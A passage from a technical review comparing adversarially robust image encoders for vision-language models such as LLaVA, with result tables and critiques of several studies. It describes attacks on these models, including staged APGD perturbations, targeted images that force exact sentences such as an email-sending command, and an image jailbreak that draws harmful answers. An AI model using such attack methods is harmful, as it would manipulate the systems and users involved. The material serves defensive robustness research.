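The loss terms that tie $g'$ to $g$, or one image's embedding to another's, are forms of regularisation, which limits the solutions that training can reach. FARE consists only of such a constraint. DAFT adds a constraint on the distances between samples, requiring each attacked image to lie nearer to its own caption than to any other image's. CARE, the method in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), applies a constraint between encoders. It starts with three copies of CLIP's image encoder that have the same weights. One follows TeCoA and learns from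 text, another follows FARE and learns from the image, and the third combines the two, whose embeddings are aligned to keep them compatible.

Training the new encoder to match the original's embeddings allows it to replace the original, but also limits what it can learn. FARE trains $g'$ to reproduce $g(x)$ even where the original was wrong, so if the original embeds a photograph of a wolf as though it showed a dog, the new encoder learns to do the same. Some of the original's output may also depend on faint texture that an attacker can easily overwrite. The new encoder must then either recover that part of the output from the altered image or deviate from the target.

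Training FARE to match the original encoder's output limits its accuracy on ImageNet. TeCoA⁴, which is free to move the embedding, correctly classifies 44.3% of attacked ImageNet photographs, compared with 33.3% for FARE⁴. On clean photographs, TeCoA² beats the original encoder by 5 points, which FARE could hardly do with that encoder's output as its target. TeCoA was also trained with the labels of the task it was tested on, so its freedom to move the embedding explains only part of the difference.

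Varying DAFT's weight $\gamma$ gives cleaner evidence because it changes only the strength of the tie. Robust accuracy at 2/255 is 36.4% when $\gamma$ is 0.1, 38.9% at 0.5, and 38.0% at 5. The encoder overfits to its captions when the tie is too weak and gains less from them when it is too strong. These differences are small, so a developer who needs a plug-in encoder loses little robust accuracy by choosing a strong tie.

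Schlarmann and colleagues faced the same trade-off when setting the learning rate. In trials with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder at a training budget of 4/255, a rate ten times higher raised accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2%, but lowered clean accuracy on the other collections from 48.6% to 44.4%. They chose the lower rate to preserve clean accuracy on those collections.

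*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a stand-in classification set departs too far from CLIP's original training, in both data and task, which weakens the encoder and limits how far its robustness carries over to other data. TeCoA's results on COCO fit this explanation. FARE's fit it less well, since FARE trains on the same images without using their classes and loses much less than TeCoA. The narrow task therefore seems to do more harm than the narrow set of images.

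The old embedding limits all of these methods because they are designed to leave the rest of the system unchanged. In large-scale adversarial pretraining, the encoder can instead learn a new embedding, and developers then train the connector and the language model to use it.

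## Does swapping in a robust encoder protect an unchanged vision-language model?

FARE keeps the new embedding close to the old one so that a developer can swap the encoder without changing the rest of the system. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B. They replaced the original CLIP ViT-L/14 with TeCoA and FARE encoders and did not retrain the connecting layers or the language models. The swap made both systems much harder to mislead, but an attacker with access to the complete system could still cut their scores by more than half.

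### The 2024 experiment

The tests covered captions for everyday photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, and answers to questions from VQAv2 and TextVQA. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about the writing in them. Clean scores come from all the available images, and attacked scores come from 500 random images per collection.

The attack is task-level and runs in stages to save time. Each captioning image has five human-written captions. The attacker runs APGD for 100 steps against each caption in turn, at half precision, which is fast but gives rougher gradients. After each run, the attacker sets aside the images for which the model's captions are already nearly worthless (a CIDEr score below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k). After all five runs, the attacker attacks the remaining images again at single precision, starting from the most damaging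 perturbation found. For questions, the attacker uses the five most common human answers and also tries to force the reply "Maybe" or "Word", which would be wrong for almost any question. Later work calls this procedure APGD-Ensemble.

The table gives the results for LLaVA. The averages cover all four collections and mix CIDEr scores with percentages, so they are useful only for comparing encoders.

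| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | Average, clean | Average, 2/255 | Average, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
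| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

With the original encoder, LLaVA has essentially no resistance, averaging 1.0 at 4/255. With FARE⁴ it averages 26.3, a large improvement but only 40% of its clean score with FARE⁴ and about a third of its clean score with the original encoder. The proportion it keeps with FARE⁴ is similar on each collection, from 37% on Flickr30k to 45% on VQAv2. Even at 2/255, half the budget that FARE⁴ was trained against, LLaVA loses 44% of its clean score.

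FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly on clean images, as it was in zero-shot classification. FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ by 9.8 points on clean images but by 2.3 under attack at 4/255, and TeCoA⁴ is slightly ahead on VQAv2 under attack. TeCoA's large drop in performance on clean images is what one would expect if LLaVA's connector receives vectors unlike those it was trained on.

The loss of accuracy on clean images also depends on the task. FARE⁴ lowers LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 74.5% to 68.3%, or by about a twelfth, but on TextVQA it lowers accuracy from 37.1% to 27.6%, or by about a quarter. Reading text in a photograph depends on fine detail, and adversarial training may train the encoder to ignore some of that detail because an attacker can alter it easily. A larger language model does not prevent the loss, as FARE⁴ lowers the TextVQA accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from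 39.1% to 29.0%. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the larger model only on clean images because the attacks take so much compute.

The robust encoder lowers scores on clean images for every user and helps only when an image has been attacked. LLaVA with FARE⁴ would have a higher average score than the original LLaVA only if attackers had altered more than about 31% of the images it receives. Few systems are attacked that often, so whether the swap is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

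OpenFlamingo gains less. With FARE⁴, it averages 47.5 on clean images and 14.3 at 4/255, only 30% of its clean score, and on TextVQA it falls to 2.9%. The same robust encoder therefore protects some systems more than others.

### Attackers who prepared their images on ordinary CLIP

All these scores are for an attacker who can compute gradients through the defended system. An attacker who doesn't know about the swap would more likely prepare images on a system with the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues simulated this by reusing the COCO images they had attacked at 4/255 through the undefended OpenFlamingo and LLaVA.

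These images transfer well between undefended systems. The ones made for OpenFlamingo lower LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two systems share only the encoder. Against LLaVA with FARE⁴ they have no visible effect. It scores 108.8 on images made for OpenFlamingo and 105.3 on images made for the undefended LLaVA, compared with 102.4 on clean images. (The attacked scores are higher because they come from a different, smaller selection of images.)

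This is the best result for a plug-in encoder, and it concerns the attacker who needs the least access. But it depends on the attacker using a different encoder from the one in the target system. Schlarmann and colleagues have published FARE's weights, so if many developers adopted FARE, an attacker could compute perturbations on it as easily as on CLIP. The transfer test does not cover that case, because all its images came from systems with the original encoder.

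### Attacks that aim for one exact sentence

The attacks described so far succeed if the answer is wrong in any way. A targeted attack tries to make the system output one particular sentence, which is harder but could do more harm. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six such sentences, including advice to sell stocks, a false claim about vaccines, a link to a web page and a command that would make an assistant send an email. They attacked 25 images for each sentence with 10,000 steps of APGD and counted a success only if LLaVA's output contained the exact sentence.

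All 150 attacks succeeded against the original encoder, even at 2/255, while none succeeded at 2/255 against any of the four robust encoders. At 4/255, five succeeded against TeCoA², three against FARE² and none against TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴. On this basis, the paper's abstract claims that stealthy attacks with manipulated images are "no longer possible" once a robust encoder replaces CLIP.

The claim is well supported within its limits. The attack was a serious test because it ran long enough to succeed against the undefended LLaVA in 100% of cases at 2/255, compared with 59.3% when limited to 500 steps. But zero successes in 150 attempts would not be surprising if the true rate were 1 or 2%, so "no longer possible" overstates the result.

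The claim also depends on what counts as stealthy. Schlarmann and colleagues consider perturbations at 2/255 completely imperceptible and think that an attentive user could notice those at 4/255. Their claim therefore does not cover the 8/255 budget that Hu and colleagues and Wang, Cao and colleagues used in their attacks on CLIP-based systems. Visibility also matters only if someone looks at the image. An assistant that processes web pages and sends emails by itself, as in one of the six scenarios, may read an image that no person sees.

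In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), Malik, Naseer and Khan ran targeted attacks on LLaVA at 4/255 and 8/255, again with 10,000 steps. They used 25 images and three sentences, two of them from the 2024 list. They describe FARE⁴'s resistance as partial at 4/255, and at 8/255 the attacks largely succeeded again. The protection against targeted attacks therefore holds near the training budget and mostly disappears at twice that budget.

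Counting only exact copies of the attacker's sentence also misses some of the damage. One of the 2024 examples is a photograph of a skier, attacked at 4/255 to make the model give the advice about stocks. On the clean photograph, LLaVA with FARE⁴ correctly described a person in a red jacket skiing down a snowy hill. On the attacked one, it did not give the advice, but it described a man standing in front of a computer screen, which is closer to the attacker's subject.

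Hossain and Imteaj measured this kind of damage by scoring LLaVA's captions under targeted attack. They tested five target sentences on 20 images each, at 4/255. Only 3 of the 100 attacks on FARE² succeeded, yet the captions averaged a CIDEr score of just 23.5. FARE⁴ never produced the target sentence, and its captions scored 75.3, while those from their own Sim-CLIP⁴ scored 84.7. A user of the FARE² system would seldom have seen the attacker's message, but would usually have received a poor description.

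### How far the reported gains depend on the attack

Schlarmann and Hein's earlier attack was a single APGD run at single precision. Schlarmann and colleagues compared it with the staged attack on 200 COCO images at 4/255. Both attacks worked against OpenFlamingo with the original encoder, leaving scores of 2.9 and 1.1. Against FARE⁴, the earlier attack left a score of 55.6 and the staged attack 21.7. The staged attack took 40 minutes on average, compared with just over five hours for the earlier one.

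A weak attack can therefore break an undefended system completely and still make a defended one look more than twice as robust as it is. A study cannot show that its attack is strong enough just by reporting that the original CLIP collapses under it.

This matters for Hossain and Imteaj's Sim-CLIP results. They too put robust encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo and kept the projection layers and language models frozen. On COCO captions in LLaVA, Sim-CLIP⁴ scores 90.3 at 4/255 and 44.3 at 8/255, compared with 83.5 and 41.6 for FARE⁴. They also report gains on two sets of questions. On OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, accuracy at 8/255 is 22.3% with Sim-CLIP⁴ and 15.3% with FARE⁴.

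Hossain and Imteaj's score of 83.5 for FARE⁴ is twice the 40.9 that Schlarmann and colleagues report for the same kind of encoder, with the same model, collection and attack budget. The undefended LLaVA also scores higher under attack, at 13.5 instead of 3.1. Hossain and Imteaj do not say which attack they used, but it was evidently much weaker. Their figures may still rank the encoders correctly, but they overstate how well every encoder resists a determined attacker.

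Their reported results also call for caution. In their table for LLaVA, Sim-CLIP² scores 125.6 on clean COCO images, above the original encoder's 121.9, although the text says that the original does best on clean inputs. For the undefended OpenFlamingo, three of the OKVQA scores (48.5 clean, 1.8 at 2/255 and 0.0 at 4/255) are identical to those that Schlarmann and colleagues published for VQAv2, and the clean VizWiz score is identical to their TextVQA score. This looks like a copying error. If so, the table exaggerates how much accuracy OpenFlamingo loses on OKVQA with the robust encoders.

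AdPO's reported lead over FARE needed the same kind of check. The 2026 re-test applied the same attack to AdPO, FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴.

### The June 2026 re-test

Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ with the official code, at a resolution of 336 pixels instead of 224, to match the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. They tested each encoder on the two captioning collections and on four sets of questions: VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA and VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. They used two attacks, a single APGD run against one correct answer and APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. The table gives average CIDEr for captions and average accuracy in per cent for questions.

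| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single run, 8/255 | Captions, ensemble, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, single run, 8/255 | Questions, ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 |

Under the stronger attack, the system with FARE⁴ keeps 15% of its clean captioning score and 29% of its clean question-answering accuracy. Sim-CLIP⁴ does about as badly. Both still do better than the original encoder, but a captioning score of 13 is too low to be of much use.

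The two attacks have the same budget and differ only in how thoroughly they search, but FARE⁴'s captioning score is three times as high under the single run as under the ensemble. The single run is especially unreliable on VQAv2, where it leaves even the undefended CLIP with 26.3% accuracy, while the ensemble reduces this to zero. Part of the accuracy that robust encoders keep under a single APGD run is therefore accuracy that an undefended system would keep too.

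The re-test did not reproduce Sim-CLIP's reported lead over FARE. Sim-CLIP⁴ had lower captioning scores than FARE⁴ on clean images and under every attack. Results on visual question answering were mixed. Under the ensemble attack, Sim-CLIP⁴ did better on OKVQA (12.8% against 8.1%) and VQAv2 (21.8% against 19.1%), but FARE⁴ had the higher average, almost entirely because of its lead on VizWiz (23.9% against 13.2%).

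Malik and colleagues tested AdPO against the ensemble attack on COCO and VQAv2. They confirm that it improves on FARE⁴ with both clean and attacked images, but conclude that both are similarly limited against strong attacks. They show this comparison only as a graph, so the size of AdPO's lead is hard to judge, but it is evidently small compared with the performance both encoders lose under attack.

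### Were the encoders plugged in or the models retrained?

Malik and colleagues' results may not apply to an unchanged system, because their paper is inconsistent about whether they only swapped the encoder or also trained the connector and the language model to use it. The abstract calls FARE⁴ and its relatives "plug-and-play baselines", which suggests a simple swap. But the text introduces the main table as a comparison under LLaVA's standard two-stage training, which would mean that each encoder got its own connector and its own fine-tuned language model.

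The scores don't show whether the rest of the system was retrained. On clean COCO images, the system with FARE⁴ scores 10% below the one with the original encoder, compared with 11% in the 2024 experiment, where FARE⁴ was definitely plugged into an unchanged system. So either the same was done here, or retraining recovered very little. Several tables in the appendix give results for models whose language model was fully fine-tuned. In these, FARE⁴'s clean COCO score rises from 108.7 to 117.9, as expected after more training, but Sim-CLIP⁴'s scores are identical to those in the main table. At least one of the tables must therefore give the wrong training setup for Sim-CLIP⁴.

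The models were probably retrained, as the main text literally states. If so, the re-test doesn't directly measure an unchanged system. The result would still be evidence against plug-in encoders, since there is no obvious reason why a connector trained on the original embeddings would handle attacked FARE⁴ embeddings better than one trained on FARE⁴ itself.

The safest comparison between the two studies uses the datasets they share and the same staged attack. On COCO, the system with FARE⁴ keeps 40% of its clean score at an attack budget of 4/255 in the 2024 study and 16% at 8/255 in the 2026 study. On VQAv2, it keeps 45% and 28%. The larger budget probably accounts for most of the difference, but the higher resolution may contribute, because a 336×336 image gives the attacker 2.25 times as many values to change as a 224×224 one.

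### Does closeness to CLIP limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues attribute the low scores to the requirement that a plug-in encoder stay compatible with CLIP's original embedding. In their view, this requirement limits how high the scores can go, even with better fine-tuning.

A simpler explanation, though at most a partial one, is that the encoders were trained at 4/255 but attacked at 8/255. Such a mismatch mattered in the 2024 results, where LLaVA under attack at 4/255 kept 28% of its clean score with FARE², trained at 2/255, and 40% with FARE⁴, trained at 4/255. A FARE encoder trained at 8/255 would probably resist 8/255 attacks better and do worse on clean images, but neither study includes one. The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation because Malik and colleagues also tested two AdvXL encoders trained at 4/255, which kept average captioning scores of 33 and 34 under the same ensemble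 attack. Their pretraining used CLIP's frozen text encoder but did not require their image embeddings to stay close to those of CLIP's image encoder.

That comparison only partly supports the ceiling because the AdvXL encoders also trained on a vast collection of images and captions from the web, while FARE made two passes over ImageNet. The better results could come from the freedom to move the embedding, the extra training, or both. The re-test helps to separate these explanations by including a ViT-B/16 that others had trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, with no requirement to resemble CLIP. Under the ensemble attack it scores 7.3 on captions and 10.1% on questions, which is worse than FARE⁴. The comparison isn't exact because this network is also smaller, but it shows that removing the tie to CLIP does not by itself make an encoder robust.

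Sim-CLIP and AdPO are further evidence that closeness to the original embedding is not the only cause. Sim-CLIP's loss does not tie the new embedding to the original one, and AdPO's does so only indirectly, yet both are about as limited as FARE. All three fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and never train on web-scale data, so limited training explains the results at least as well as closeness does.

If the main problem is too little adversarial training, training FARE for longer on more varied images could produce a better plug-in encoder for developers who want to leave the rest of the system unchanged. If the problem is the need to stay close to CLIP's embedding, no plug-in encoder can do much better, because an encoder that moves far from that embedding needs a new connector. Training two encoders on the same web-scale data, one with FARE's target and one without, would distinguish between these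 explanations.

### Images that lead to harmful answers

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. An attacker can jailbreak a vision-language model by optimising an image so that the model becomes more willing to answer harmful questions. Schlarmann and colleagues ran one such attack, published by Qi and colleagues in 2023, separately against LLaVA with CLIP, with TeCoA⁴ and with FARE⁴. They then presented each attacked image with 40 harmful prompts and counted how many led to a harmful answer.

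| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The budgets are much larger than in the other tests, up to 16 times the training budget of the robust encoders. Yet with FARE⁴, the image adds only two or three harmful answers at 16/255 and 32/255, and ten at 64/255. Most of those ten come from prompts for attacks on people's identity, where the count rises from 3 to 9 out of 11. For prompts about crime, it rises only from 1 to 2 out of 13.

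A robust encoder limits how many more harmful answers an adversarial image can draw from LLaVA, but it does not make the language model itself any safer. Even without an attack, LLaVA gives about a third of the harmful answers, whichever encoder it uses. Schlarmann and colleagues call the result preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, since research on jailbreak attacks is still active. It is also odd that an encoder that loses most of its captioning score at 8/255 resists jailbreaks at 32/255. One possible reason is that the jailbreak attack must find a single image that works for many prompts, while the captioning attacks tailor a perturbation to each image and its correct captions.

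### Mistakes about objects in ordinary images

Robust encoders also make LLaVA less accurate about what a clean photograph contains. The usual test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the picture. Its main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of present objects that a model finds with the share of its yes answers that are correct. Schlarmann and colleagues report that the average F1 score falls from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with FARE², 76.3 with FARE⁴ and 72.2 with TeCoA⁴. The re-test by Malik and colleagues shows a similar drop, from 86.4 with the original to 77.1 with FARE⁴ and 74.3 with Sim-CLIP⁴.

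LLaVA's errors on POPE seem to be mostly failures to report objects that are present, although both studies present it as a test of hallucination, which suggests reporting things that aren't there. Malik and colleagues also report plain accuracy, which is 87.1% with the original encoder and 80.2% with FARE⁴. Because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, the two measures together allow a rough estimate of each kind of error. LLaVA misses about 34% of the present objects with FARE⁴ and about 19% with the original encoder. It wrongly reports about 6% of the absent objects with FARE⁴ and about 7% with the original. In an example from the 2024 paper, LLaVA with a TeCoA encoder likewise answered no when asked about people who were clearly visible in the photograph.

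Accuracy falls less on illustrated science questions. LLaVA scores 64.5% with the original encoder, 62.3% with FARE⁴ and 59.9% with TeCoA⁴. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that FARE does not harm LLaVA's ability to reason. But the prompts also include a written explanation of the relevant concept, so a model can answer some questions with little use of the picture. The larger losses on POPE and TextVQA are a better guide for a developer whose users rely on the system to interpret images correctly.

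## What changes when the whole model is trained around a robust encoder?

Developers who retrain the connector and the language model do not need an encoder that stays close to CLIP's embedding, so the encoder can learn a new embedding from far more data than FARE's two passes over ImageNet. Under task-level attacks at 8/255, models built this way keep roughly half of their clean scores, while LLaVA with FARE⁴ kept 15% on captions and 29% on questions. The method does not help existing systems built on CLIP.

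### Where attacked images can enter the training

Attacked images can enter while the encoder is being trained, or during either of LLaVA's own two training stages. Stage 1 fits the connector on captioned images, and stage 2, called instruction tuning, trains the connector and the language model together on questions and answers. Both stages use the same loss, which is low when the model gives each correct word $y_t$ a high probability after the words before it:

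$$L(x, q, y) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q)$$

The simplest robust system trains the encoder on attacked images, then uses ordinary images in both LLaVA stages. Adversarial instruction tuning also attacks the images in stage 2. Each attack changes the images to raise the loss $L$, and each update changes the model to lower it. Suppose the model gives the correct word "dog" a probability of 0.5 on the clean photograph, which adds 0.69 to the loss. If the attack cuts the probability to 0.1, the word adds 2.30, and training then updates the model to lower this loss.

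Because this attack targets the answer rather than the embedding, every attack step requires a pass through the language model. With three PGD steps, each batch takes about four times as much computation as ordinary tuning.

### An encoder trained on attacked images from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder called ΔCLIP from scratch on attacked images. It is a ViT-H/14, which is larger than the ViT-L/14 in LLaVA. Its training data come from DataComp-1B, a collection of web images and captions. Half of the captions are original and half are synthetic.

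The loss is CLIP's contrastive loss, computed on attacked images. PGD changes each image so that it matches the wrong captions in the batch, and the image encoder learns to match it with the right one. Wang, Xie and colleagues pretrained the text encoder on clean data and kept it frozen. They also added a loss for generating captions, which improved both clean and robust performance in early experiments.

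Double Visual Defense, the paper that introduced ΔCLIP, estimates that adversarial training often adds five to ten times more compute to an already expensive training run. To limit this, most of ΔCLIP's training used small images. The encoder processed 5.12 billion images at 112 pixels a side with two PGD steps, then 512 million at 224 pixels with three steps, and 128 million at 336 pixels with four. An image has 64 patches at the smallest size and 576 at the largest. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two phases and 8/255 in the last. In total, ΔCLIP processed about 2,250 times as many images as FARE did in its two passes over ImageNet.

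In zero-shot classification of ImageNet photographs, ΔCLIP scores 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255, compared with 35.4% under the same attack for FARE⁴. The difference is much larger on car models, where ΔCLIP scores 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% on attacked ones, compared with 63.8% and 12.7% for FARE⁴. Wang, Xie and colleagues think brief fine-tuning overfits the encoder to ImageNet, and the results on cars fit that explanation.

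ΔCLIP is not robust on every kind of image, however. On EuroSAT's clean satellite photographs, it scores 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP. Under attack, it scores 5.0%, which is worse than guessing at random among the ten classes. Training on a huge web collection evidently does not guarantee good results on kinds of images that are rare in that collection.

### ΔCLIP inside LLaVA

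Wang, Xie and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on ΔCLIP, once with ordinary instruction tuning and twice with adversarial instruction tuning, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They tested the models with the staged attack from the 2024 FARE experiment. The table gives CIDEr for COCO and accuracy in per cent for the two sets of questions.

| Encoder and instruction tuning | COCO, clean | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 8/255 |
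|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP at 224 pixels, ordinary | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 17.7 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial at 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 43.9 | 43.3 | 19.4 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 22.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. With ordinary tuning, LLaVA already keeps 64% of its clean COCO score under attack at 8/255. Averaged over these three collections and Flickr30k, adversarial tuning at 4/255 lowers the score on clean images by 1.5 points and raises the score under attack by 2.6. Tuning at 8/255 lowers the clean score by about 9 points and raises the score under attack by about 5, so it makes sense mainly for a developer who expects strong attacks.

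In a separate test at 336 pixels, the original encoder does slightly better than ΔCLIP at answering questions about clean images, with 76.6% on VQAv2 and 46.1% on TextVQA, against 75.9% and 45.1% for ΔCLIP. That loss of at most one point is still far smaller than FARE's. The table shows ΔCLIP ahead of the original, but there the original receives smaller images. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because ΔCLIP is also a bigger network with newer training data and better captions. The same network trained on the same data without attacks might score higher than both encoders.

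The benefit of adversarial tuning is clearer against targeted attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make the models output six target sentences, using 10 images for each sentence and 5,000 steps of APGD. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65% of attempts against FARE⁴ and in 55% against ΔCLIP with ordinary tuning. Adversarial tuning at 4/255 lowered the rate to 20%, and tuning at 8/255 lowered it to 3.3%. The captions were still poor, with an average CIDEr score of 37 for the most resistant model. Some of the attacked images also contained visible fragments of the target sentence, so the attack worked partly by writing text into the image.

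Only one of the 60 attacks on FARE⁴ succeeded at 8/255, whereas Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks at that budget mostly succeed against it. They ran twice as many steps and used a FARE encoder retrained for larger images, and either could explain the difference.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that their models can serve as drop-in replacements for CLIP and LLaVA in many cases. That holds for someone training a new system, or for a user who can replace their whole LLaVA model. An already trained LLaVA would need a new connector before it could use the robust encoder.

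### A cheap test of which encoders suit a language model

Training LLaVA around every available robust encoder would be expensive. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, therefore devised a quick test to apply beforehand, and Malik and colleagues extended it in 2026. The test asks whether a single matrix $W$ can convert the robust encoder's output into CLIP's embedding. With $g$ for CLIP's image encoder and $g_r$ for the robust one, the 2026 paper gives the loss over a batch of $B$ images as

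$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1 - \cos\big(g(x_i),\, W g_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

If CLIP's vector for an image is (3, 4) and the converted vector is (4, 3), their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. The appendix and the 2025 paper instead use the squared distance, which is 2 here. The choice probably matters little, because the test's last step compares directions.

Both encoders stay frozen while $W$ is fitted to clean ImageNet photographs. The converted embedding can then be used with CLIP's text encoder for zero-shot classification. A ten-step PGD attack at 1/255 perturbs each image to lower its similarity to the sentence for its class.

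An encoder does well only if its output contains the information in CLIP's embedding, in a form that a matrix can extract, and that information remains stable under attack. Both conditions matter for LLaVA, whose connector is also small. An encoder trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes may discard details that do not help with that task, and no connector can restore them.

In the test, two very large networks, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, retained much of CLIP's ability to classify images and resisted the attack. Both were first trained to match attacked web images with text, using CLIP's frozen text encoder, and then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Four smaller networks adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. In the 2025 version, the two ImageNet-only networks, a ViT-B and a ResNet-101, scored below 60% under attack on every collection.

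Malik and colleagues say that the test predicts which encoders will work in a language model. It correctly ranked the three tested encoders that they then used in LLaVA (both AdvXL networks and the ViT-B/16). But three encoders in two very different groups are weak support for a general claim. The reported test does not include the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which later gave the best results, so it is unknown whether the test can rank good encoders or only reject bad ones.

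### AdvXL and AdvXLCLIP in LLaVA

Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder using the standard two-stage procedure. This comparison also includes AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, which they describe as versions of AdvXL without the final ImageNet stage. The attack was APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. Caption scores are CIDEr averaged over two datasets, and question-answering scores are percentage accuracy averaged over four.

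| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 | TextVQA alone, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| AdvXL-H | Web, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| AdvXL-G | Web, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
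| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 39.0 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE⁴ by 28.5 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points under this attack. Both use the ViT-L/14 architecture, so encoder size cannot explain the lead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues improved the fine-tuning of the encoder alone, and their best result at 8/255, with DAFT, beat FARE by only 1.8 CIDEr points and 1.4 percentage points. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H does slightly better still on captions, averaging 100.0 clean and 44.2 under attack.

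The final ImageNet stage seems to hurt performance. AdvXL-G is much larger than AdvXLCLIP-L but scores lower in every column, and the gap is widest on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. Training for classification does not reward an encoder for preserving details such as the letters on a sign, so it may lose much of what it learned from web captions. TeCoA's drops in performance outside ImageNet have a similar explanation.

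Even the best of these models, LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L, loses 57% of its clean captioning score and half of its accuracy on questions under attack. It recognises objects in ordinary photographs better than LLaVA with FARE⁴, with an F1 score of 83.4 on POPE, compared with 77.1 for FARE⁴ and 86.4 for the original encoder. Malik and colleagues also tested AdvXLCLIP-L in a version of OpenFlamingo with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its average of clean and attacked scores was higher than those of CLIP and FARE⁴ on every task.

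*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026), a paper about a test-time defence, independently tests one of the earlier models, the 2025 LLaVA with AdvXL-G. That model averages 65.9 on clean images and 45.1 under APGD at 4/255, compared with 80.7 and 16.2 for the undefended LLaVA. These figures support the main finding, but the two systems may not have faced equally strong attacks. AdvXL-G's COCO score of 76.5 almost equals the 76.6 that Malik, Shamshad and colleagues measured with the staged attack. The undefended LLaVA's score of 15.0 is close to the 12.9 that a single APGD run left in the 2026 study, and well above the 3.6 left by the staged attack in 2025. If AdvXL-G faced the stronger attack, the comparison understates its advantage.

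### The further gain from adversarial instruction tuning

Malik and colleagues added adversarial instruction tuning to LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L. They attacked the images with three PGD steps at 4/255. They kept the encoder frozen, trained the connector in full, and trained the language model through LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, the average captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the captioning score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. The change would raise the overall captioning average only if more than about two thirds of the images were attacked. For questions, the threshold is a little over a third.

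Accuracy improved on all four sets of questions, so the gain does not depend on one unusual set. The method is not very sensitive to its settings. One PGD step gave a captioning score of 42.1, and five gave 42.7. Also attacking the images in stage 1 gave 42.0 on captions and 30.7% on questions, which hardly justifies the extra compute.

The gain is small because a robust encoder leaves little for the later parts to correct. In the same paper's noise experiment, the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings after the connector was about 0.95 in the adversarially tuned model, but only 0.53 in LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The language model can learn to tolerate small changes in the embeddings, but it cannot recover the original image when the encoder's output represents a different one.

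### Two cases where adversarial tuning made LLaVA worse

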